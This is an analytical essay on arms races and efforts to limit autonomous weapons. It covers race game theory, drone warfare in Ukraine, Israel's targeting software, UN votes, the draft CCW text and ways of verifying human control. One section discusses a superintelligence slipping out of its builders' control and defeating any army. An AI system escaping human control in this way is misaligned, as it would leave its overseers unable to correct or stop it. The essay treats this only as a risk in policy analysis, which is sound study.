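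Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a competitor can build a larger lead before its rival notices. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model of restraint between two countries in which the difficulty of deterring a secret advance depends on how long the other country has to respond. For autonomous weapons that time might be short, since an army could switch off an approval requirement in an afternoon.

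An arms control agreement also needs someone willing to punish violations. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which a company that ignores safety may be found out, after which customers reject its products and it earns nothing. A state that arms in secret has no customers to punish it, so its rival must do so by building the weapon that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

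In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can have a drawback when trust is moderate. Each side may be tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, so neither stops first. The problem disappears once detection is fast enough.

### Races that risk a disaster

States choose how carefully to build as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad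 as a disaster.

According to the formulas, when two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster rises as they learn more about capabilities. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent. If each knows both teams' capabilities, it is 42 percent. Halving the enmity cuts the last two figures to 19 and 23 percent.

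Information about a rival's progress is dangerous in a race because a team that finds its rival close behind knows that taking precautions could make it lose. A race narrative could do harm by reporting that the two countries are nearly level, and also by making the rival's victory seem as bad as a disaster.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, however small the lead, and that no team can decline to race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add an element of luck, so a state with a small lead may still lose. In their model, knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads are nearly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

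The information in both models is also about how good a rival is at building something that everyone is already building, while arms inspectors want to know whether the rival is building it at all. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to be cautious about publishing rankings of national AI power. It is a much weaker argument against checking compliance with a ban, although an inspection can also reveal a rival's skill.

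*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states, a leader and a laggard, that can each deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Both would rather lose than suffer a shared disaster. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't deploy the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys early despite the risk. In that case, helping the laggard catch up would make a disaster less likely, because it could compete without taking such large risks.

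*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the point about laggards. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and they were also more likely to choose it again after a round in which both players had chosen it. They often took the risk even when the chance of harm to themselves could reach 90 percent. Laboratory participants have less to lose than defence ministries, but the result suggests that telling officials they are falling behind could make them more reckless.

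*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns engineers that when states are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may persuade them to deploy it, which can cancel the benefit or even raise the total risk. For example, better target recognition would make each strike by an autonomous weapon less likely to hit the wrong target, but more armies might then stop requiring an operator's approval. The improvement would do less harm if states had been holding back because of cost or law rather than safety.

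One competitor's restraint is a poor substitute for an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies approaching superhuman AI. They get through the dangerous period in 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if all three followed the rule. Gan attributes most of the extra risk from racing to the prize for coming first, at least when the danger is very high. But Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at a chosen speed, so the model doesn't show that a prize drives real companies.

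### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

Some Americans argue that the United States must build artificial superintelligence before China does, because the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Artificial superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise but reject the conclusion. They also assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about survival.

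Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, even the likely winner should fear the race. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. If the leader does finish, it may lose control of a system that can defeat any army. The sudden leap that would make its advantage decisive would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. If the leader keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint to building superintelligence first, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

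In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (This takes the second number in each cell of their table as the row player's payoff. In the usual order, restraint would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

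Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Katzke and Futerman treat the two outcomes as equally bad for the United States, so they expect it to build, since that carries the smaller risk. By the same arithmetic, it would wait only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would hold back.

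A leader therefore needs 11 percent confidence in the rival in one illustration and 90 percent in the other. The two differ mainly because the first assumes mutual restraint is much better than winning, while the second counts only the risk of the worst outcome. Nobody can measure these values in advance, so a race narrative can influence how leaders estimate them. If leaders think winning would be safe and glorious, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who expects to control the superintelligence may even welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman list as a danger.

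In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. They object that racing makes the other country more likely to race, which the usual payoff matrix leaves out because it treats the rival's choice as fixed. If China would hold back unless it saw an American crash programme, the United States would lose the chance of mutual restraint by starting one.

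This argument does not carry over easily to autonomous weapons. A swarm of drones might win a battle, but it probably wouldn't disable a nuclear deterrent or permanently escape its owner's control, so its owner has less to fear from winning. Katzke and Futerman leave military drones to separate agreements, and doubt that arms control can work for AI in general because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents limits on lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. A state does best by accelerating while the other side limits itself, and worst by keeping the limits while the other side cheats.

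*GT-HarmBench* assumes those values, so the scenario isn't evidence of what real governments want. But it seems to describe drones more accurately than Katzke and Futerman's table does, since armies plainly see a use for them. If so, an agreement on autonomous weapons would depend more on detection, and less on trust, than one on superintelligence.

### Objections to blaming the narrative

A race narrative may describe real incentives rather than create them. If autonomous weapons give a large advantage to the side that has them alone, then 5 was already the right value for building alone, and A's leaders have only learned it. Stopping the speeches would delay that knowledge without making them safer. Han and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, answer, much as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh did, that belief in a race may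 do harm whether or not it is true. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show how often the belief is false.

The belief was false, or at least greatly exaggerated, in the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built missiles quickly in response. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 such missiles when it discovered its mistake in 1961, and the Soviet Union had 4.

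The missile gap is a good historical match for the fall in *p* from 0.6 to 0.4, except that the Americans kept building missiles after they learned that the Soviets were not ahead. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Fear of Soviet numbers may have started the build-up, but something else must have helped to keep it going.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to build superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which would be surprising from a government determined to win. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and this evidence doesn't rule out competition over drones. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes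 hold.

*AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that a race can also give states reasons to cooperate if they regard it as a matter of survival.

Fear can make restraint easier if leaders fear the race itself rather than losing it. In the original game, if they come to see a race as dangerous for everyone, so that the value of both building falls from 2 to 1.2, A needs only a one in six chance that B will hold back to do the same. Fear of losing raised that requirement to five in six. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, competitors always race when the risk of a shared disaster is low, may race or hold back when it is moderate, and stop racing at full speed when it is high.

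But fear of a shared disaster may not be enough if the prize is large. If A gets 5 for building alone and 1.2 when both build, it still builds whatever it believes about B. The fear helps only when combined with detection, where it lowers the required chance of catching a cheat from 33 to 26 percent. A narrative in which one nation wins and the others lose mostly encourages fear of losing. Warnings that everyone might lose, such as the war message in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, differ from that narrative even when they use the word "race".

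Another defence of racing is that a credible threat to compete can persuade a rival to negotiate. If B expects A to hold back whatever happens, B can build alone and get 5. If B knows that A will build unless they both agree not to, B can get 4 by agreeing or 2 by racing, so it should agree. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead in AI so that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that Washington would still care about safety rules once it was winning.

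In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They suggest that when the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the leader's advantage is neither too large nor too small. A government that wants such a bargain should therefore be wary of pulling as far ahead as it can.

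A threat to compete also works only if the rival believes that the competition will end once it agrees to limits. The country making the threat has to convince its rival that it will build autonomous weapons if the rival does, and that it will stop if the rival stops. Promising to win the race makes the threat to build more believable but the commitment to stop less believable. A president who has told voters that the country must dominate AI will find it hard to persuade a foreign government that the country would settle for a treaty.

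### What would tell the explanations apart

If talk of a race only reflects real incentives, a government's position on limits should follow what its rival tests, buys and deploys, and soften when intelligence shows that the rival is weaker than it seemed. If the talk itself influences governments, positions should harden after the rhetoric changes, even without new evidence about the rival. Officials' private confidence that the rival would keep an agreement should fall first, so cabinet papers would be better evidence than speeches.

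A government's reaction to a rival's pause would show whether it is driven more by distrust or by the desire to win. A government that is racing mainly because it distrusts its rival should slow down when it sees the rival do so. One that mainly wants to win will treat the pause as a chance to get ahead, and will hold back only if its work is likely to be detected and met with a response.

If leaders fear a shared disaster, they should propose limits on their own weapons as well as their rival's, and accept inspectors. If they ask only for a larger budget, they are probably more afraid of losing the race. A build-up meant as a bargaining chip should come with terms for ending it. If the rival meets those terms and the programme continues anyway, the government wanted the weapons for their own sake.

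## War in Ukraine and Gaza and the turn to the General Assembly, 2022 to 2025

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two months after the failed review conference, started an arms race in the strict sense, with each army changing its drones and jammers in response to the other's, often within weeks. Several of these changes reduced the pilot's role in attacks. In Gaza, from October 2023, Israel used software that proposed targets faster than its officers had ever found them. Meanwhile, states frustrated by the consensus rule in Geneva took the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly, where no single government has a veto.

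### Jamming and the drone's last kilometre

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars and carries an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and steers it into the target by radio. When a jammer drowns out the signal, the pilot loses the picture or the controls, and the drone usually misses. The signal may also fade when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets.

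Engineers responded by letting software finish the attack. The pilot picks out a tank on the screen, and the software then tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. Jamming the control link then achieves little, because the drone no longer needs the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Armies bought this guidance in large quantities, and in 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

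A drone becomes an autonomous weapon system when its operator sends it towards a stretch of the front where radio does not work and its software finds a vehicle there and attacks it. Jungherr and colleagues call the drones that have given Ukraine an advantage "autonomous", but most of them probably home in on a target the pilot has chosen, which does not make them autonomous weapon systems. The engineering step between the two is fairly small, because the same software can recognise a tank with or without a pilot.

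Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. From 2024, first Russian and then Ukrainian units flew drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, often for ten kilometres or more. The fibre carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio link to jam, and the pilot keeps control until impact. However, the fibre can snag, and each drone still needs a pilot, so an army short of pilots has a reason to want autonomy even if nobody is jamming its drones.

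### What anyone has documented

In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had attacked Russian forces autonomously on a small scale. Saker said the drone could recognise 64 types of military object. No independent record of the strikes accompanied the claim, and Saker had a commercial interest in making it.

The evidence for Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself and that it carried a computer built around an Nvidia module. A captured computer is better evidence than an advertisement, but it shows only what the drone might do. The drone's logs would record whether an operator approved a particular strike, or its crew would know, but neither army publishes such records.

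In 2021, UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters with the Kargu-2, a Turkish munition programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer replied that an operator has to approve each attack. The investigators did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a victim by itself.

Drones that home in on targets chosen by a pilot are therefore well documented, and there are credible reports of drones that can choose their own targets. There is little evidence that either army routinely let drones do so before the end of 2025. Bondar found that people in Ukraine still made the decision to attack. But officials expected this to change. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

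### Israel's target lists

The Israeli systems used in Gaza that attracted the most attention were decision-support systems. One, called the Gospel, proposes buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said officers used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021.

Another, Lavender, rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

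According to the same officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the full list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the army knows how many of them the army attacked. The error rate also does not count relatives and neighbours killed in the strikes. The officers said that early in the war the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, who was often attacked at home.

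The Israeli army disputes this account. It told *The Guardian* that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. The army has not released the sample or its review records, so outsiders can't test either version. The officers' account is detailed and several of them agreed on its main points, but they were anonymous, and the 20-second figure may not apply to every unit or month.

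A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered Lavender or the Gospel, because a person approved every strike. If the officers are right, that approval meant very little, and states could ban every autonomous weapon while still permitting strikes that software has in effect selected.

### A declaration, a deadline and a nuclear promise

The United States responded to the spread of military AI with voluntary rules. It published a Political Declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapon systems, and train staff not to trust software too readily. They also agree to test systems throughout their life cycles and to be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. More than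 fifty governments had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but Russia and China had not.

The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is broader than any proposal under discussion in Geneva. However, it prohibits nothing, and no body checks whether governments comply. The February version also included a commitment to human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons, which the revision left out.

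On 5 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to negotiate a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The date had no legal force, but it gave campaigners a deadline that coincided with the CCW's next review conference.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments describe each other as rivals in AI, but they had agreed on a limit to its military use. The limit was easy to accept because the United States had already adopted it as policy in 2022 and neither leader wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or set up any means of verification.

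A year later, Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. States adopted it by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The resolution demanded human control over whole systems, including those that handle warnings and communications, while the promise made in Lima concerned only the decision to use the weapons. The American vote therefore did not break that promise, but it does show that the United States was prepared to go little further.

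### Three votes in New York

The General Assembly can open talks by majority vote, and states outside the CCW can take part, but it can't impose a weapons treaty on anyone. Austria led the effort. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), its first resolution on the subject, asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) added consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) blames a few states, above all the United States, for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

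| Date | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | 11: China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3: Belarus, North Korea, Russia | 15: China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, Ukraine |
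| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 7: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |

The United States voted in favour twice and then against. Its delegates explained the change at the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025). They objected to a paragraph that praised the expert group's draft as a milestone, and to another that asked the CCW's parties to complete it "with a view to future negotiations", because the parties had agreed to neither. They also called the May 2025 consultations in New York unhelpful. Two weeks earlier, in the United States' *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), they had called the expert group the best forum for the subject and invited more countries to endorse Washington's own draft articles.

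These are arguments about procedure. The US delegates gave a much broader reason for opposing a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the United States had supported in 2024 (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, they promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", which they said would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. They did not mention China or a race, though a government that thought it was in one would probably have the same worries about innovation.

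The change of president in January 2025 explains the American vote better than any battlefield event does. Bjertén and Varella list other texts that the United States opposed that autumn, including one on an arms race in space that states had adopted without a vote since 2020. The American vote on autonomous weapons was part of a general turn against UN resolutions, so it is weak evidence that the United States had changed its position on the weapons themselves.

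Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which all border Russia or Ukraine, voted in favour in 2023 but abstained in 2024. The 2024 resolution also set up talks outside the CCW. In 2025 the sponsors dropped any mandate for more of these talks, which Stop Killer Robots regretted in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and only Poland of the six abstained again. Before that vote, Britain spoke for fifteen countries, including five of the six, and insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW. The choice of forum seems to have mattered to the six at least as much as any desire for the weapons that the war may have created, although insisting on the CCW also means insisting on a veto, because the CCW decides by consensus.

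India moved furthest towards the majority, voting against in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in 2025. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right place for the subject.

States also voted on the 2025 resolution paragraph by paragraph, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records the results. The paragraph on future negotiations received 138 votes, 26 fewer than the whole resolution, with 5 states against and 14 abstaining. A paragraph expressing concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race" passed by 149 votes to none, with 8 abstentions.

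### The draft at the end of 2025

The expert group in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS) still had no negotiating mandate, but Article 36 argues in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* that a common draft could bring states' positions closer. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising that draft. In the version of 18 December 2025, the group recorded only provisional agreement, with no part final until the whole text was agreed.

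The draft added a clause to its description of a system that can identify, select and engage a target. Under this clause, a system still fits the description if an operator has set the parameters of the target. Without it, the maker of a munition programmed to look for tanks could argue that a person had already chosen the target. The description also covers weapons used only to damage objects. States may later exclude some types of system, which could include missile defences.

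The prohibitions add little to existing law. States could not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They could not direct autonomous weapons at civilians, or use them if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. They would also refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

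The restrictions are more specific and follow the Red Cross proposal of 2021 fairly closely. Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed", and states should ensure it by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also keep a system from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning, confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. Because the draft uses "should" throughout this list, the measures would not be binding even in a treaty unless states changed that word.

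A jammed drone can't receive an order to abort, so the supervision that the Red Cross proposed would rule out most uses under heavy jamming. Under the draft, however, a state should make sure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself, so a drone that disables itself on a timer would pass. The draft would therefore allow the weapon that the war in Ukraine is encouraging armies to build, provided that its user keeps it to a small area and a short flight.

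Most of the recorded objections to the December text come from an online meeting in January 2026 with observers (countries outside the CCW, international organisations and campaigners). Reaching Critical Will reports that some wanted an explicit ban on weapons that target people, which the draft lacks. Others disliked the word "significantly" in the passage on machine learning, or objected that legal reviews, testing and training were only recommendations. Some also criticised the exception for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken it from the treaty on cluster munitions, but that treaty bans a defined class of weapon and requires states to report what they keep. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), asked for the deletion of "lethal", a word China considers essential.

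Unlike observers, Russia and the United States can block a decision, and their objections were more basic. Russia told the General Assembly's committee in November 2025 that it still saw no need for new law. The United States would not accept that the draft should lead to negotiations. But in September, 42 states had issued a statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A working paper submitted to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) that November called the text, as it stood, a sufficient basis for fulfilling the group's mandate.

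### Urgency, or a stake in having no rules

Campaigners saw the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as proof that rules were urgently needed. Armies were already closer to fielding autonomous weapons than they had been in 2013. The General Assembly votes suggest that most governments agreed with the campaigners, at least when agreeing did not commit them to anything.

The wars also gave some governments more to lose from restrictions on autonomous weapons. In 2017 Russia had complained that there were no working examples of these weapons to discuss. By November 2025 it was defending the same conclusion with a different argument, telling the committee that they could be more effective than weapons with human operators and make fewer mistakes. Israel, which had abstained twice, voted against the resolution in 2025. Speaking at the same meeting as Russia, Lithuania explained its withdrawal from the landmine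 treaty by saying it could not accept "unilateral constraints that would undermine its self-defense", reasoning that would apply equally to drones.

I find the second reading more persuasive for the countries whose consent matters most, but it's easy to exaggerate what they would give up. The homing drones that Ukraine and Russia use in large numbers fall outside the draft's description, and a drone that searches a small area for tanks would be allowed. The draft would discourage weapons that search for people to attack or that roam widely for hours. Neither army is known to depend on such weapons yet. Their main interest is in keeping the option to use them in a longer war or a worse shortage of pilots.

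The wars make it harder to blame race narratives for the deadlock. A government that has lost drones to jamming has a reason to want autonomy regardless of any rhetoric about leading the world in AI. When Russia, Iran and the United States explained their 2025 votes on autonomous weapons, they argued about law, definitions and the proper forum, and none mentioned a national AI race. Race narratives may still have influenced them, since diplomats don't always give their governments' real reasons. But the resolution itself describes a race only as a danger, and no government voted against the paragraph containing that warning.

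## Whether limits on autonomous weapons could be verified

A state that limits its own autonomous weapons will want to know whether its enemies are doing the same. A loitering munition can be built to strike with or without an operator's approval. An inspector who saw two of them on their launchers, one set to require approval and the other not, could not tell them apart, and a technician could switch either one within minutes. Gubrud and Altmann warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that turning a remotely controlled weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

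Missiles are easier to check than autonomous weapons because the differences that matter are physical. The Soviet SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They find no comparable measurement for AI. A satellite photograph might show how many munitions an army has, but not how autonomously they are set to operate.

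### Inspecting the software

Inspectors could ask to read a munition's code. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks armed forces would find this much too intrusive and could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes inspecting only the part of the system that releases the weapon. On a drone that carries missiles, inspectors would trace where a command to fire can come from, without seeing the operating system or the fuel controls. A software checkpoint might accept target coordinates from an AI program but take the order to fire only from the operator's console. If the order could also come from a part that inspectors can't see, they would have to assume that AI could give it.

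This design suits a large drone better than a loitering munition, which attacks by diving into its target. Hidden navigation software could steer the munition into a lorry without sending a command to fire. The checkpoint would have to control the fuse instead, so that the warhead stayed inert until a person approved that particular target.

Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide up in this way. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips instead, but a small drone may need only an ordinary processor. A device on each weapon could also alert inspectors when the weapon's software changes. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a routine update on the eve of a war could then look like cheating.

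More recent proposals would build verification into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor that would certify what an AI chip is doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Two states could use such processors to show each other that their drones need a human in the loop. Aarne and Petrie call the military version "quite speculative". Nobody has worked out how to turn a treaty commitment into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. An army also has physical access to its own drones for years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial chip security and hardware that could resist a state with such access.

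### Sealing a record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro and Sparrow helped to found. They designed a scheme to prove that a person ordered each attack, having given up on proving that a weapon can't attack by itself. Proving that a person gave the order is easier because the order leaves a trace.

1. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands it received, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander were. Their identity codes might be stored in physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
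2. When the operator orders an attack, software computes a "hash" of the record covering the moments up to and including the order. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work back from the code to the file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code.
3. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time. The state keeps the record itself.
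4. The console sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from an international body visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the codes.
6. If someone later questions an attack, the body asks the state for the original record, computes its hash again and compares the two codes.

If a state edited the video after the attack, the video's code would no longer match the original. If the console's time for the order was later than the weapon's time for the shot, the order can't have caused the shot. If the weapon's box has no code from the console, there is no proof that the two were in contact.

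Arms controllers have considered similar methods before. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use cryptographic codes to declare their conventional forces in Europe.

The hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which concerns civilian software, compares a logbook written by an aircraft's crew with a flight recorder that the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The glass box resembles the flight recorder, but it seals whatever the army's console feeds into it. An army could let software give the order while an operator sat with both hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a command came from a particular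 person is difficult.

Until it asked for a record, the international body would know little more than that a registered weapon had attacked at a certain time. If its database leaked, an enemy could use these times to work out how often each console was in use. Gubrud and Altmann overlook this when they say that a leak would reveal only "strings of gibberish". Inspectors would learn much more from the full record, including how long the operator looked at the target. They could therefore identify an operator who approved a new picture every two seconds, which they could not do by examining the munition.

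Altmann expects the body to wait until the information no longer matters to the fighting, which would take months but probably not much longer than a year. It could choose attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person can or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled.

Inspectors would not have to check many attacks. If they examined a random 1 percent, and an army had let software decide 100 attacks, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one of those 100. But this assumes that all 100 are on the inspectors' list. An army that cheated would more likely use weapons without glass boxes, so inspectors would also have to start from wreckage and ask the army for the matching record.

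A loitering munition destroys its glass box when it strikes. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the console just before impact, but a jammer can block that message, and jamming is a main reason why armies want autonomy. The console's records might then prove that an operator picked out a tank before the link failed, though not that the munition hit the same tank. Altmann lists weapons that destroy themselves and possible methods of cheating among the problems that still need research. Cost should be a smaller problem, because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

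The scheme also checks compliance with a stricter rule than the one being discussed in Geneva. It assumes that a person must approve every attack, whereas the expert group's draft would let a munition choose its own targets within limits on area, time and type of target. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) argues that the war in Ukraine has left the approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead", and proposes holding commanders responsible for the program they select and the area they mark on a map.

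Sealed records could be adapted to such a rule. At launch, the glass box could seal the map, the time limit and the list of permitted targets, and inspectors could later compare these with where and when the munition struck. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes some of the parts, including a register of autonomous military systems and cryptographically approved mission plans. For some kinds of engagement, the system could use force only if each designated officer's separate software control allowed it. But the paper's design is for a government supervising its own forces, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

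### Limits on features, targets and testing

Altmann thinks the easiest rule to verify would be a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles, because bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts under the wings are visible. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest limits on size, weight, endurance or payload. States worried about swarms that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. Limits on endurance would be particularly useful because a munition whose battery lasts ten minutes can't search a province. Limiting the battery would therefore enforce part of what the Red Cross wants from limits on time and area.

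These rules would also prohibit weapons that a person fully controls, including the cheap piloted drones that Ukraine and Russia both depend on. They would miss improvised weapons, since a soldier can arm a shop-bought quadcopter with a grenade.

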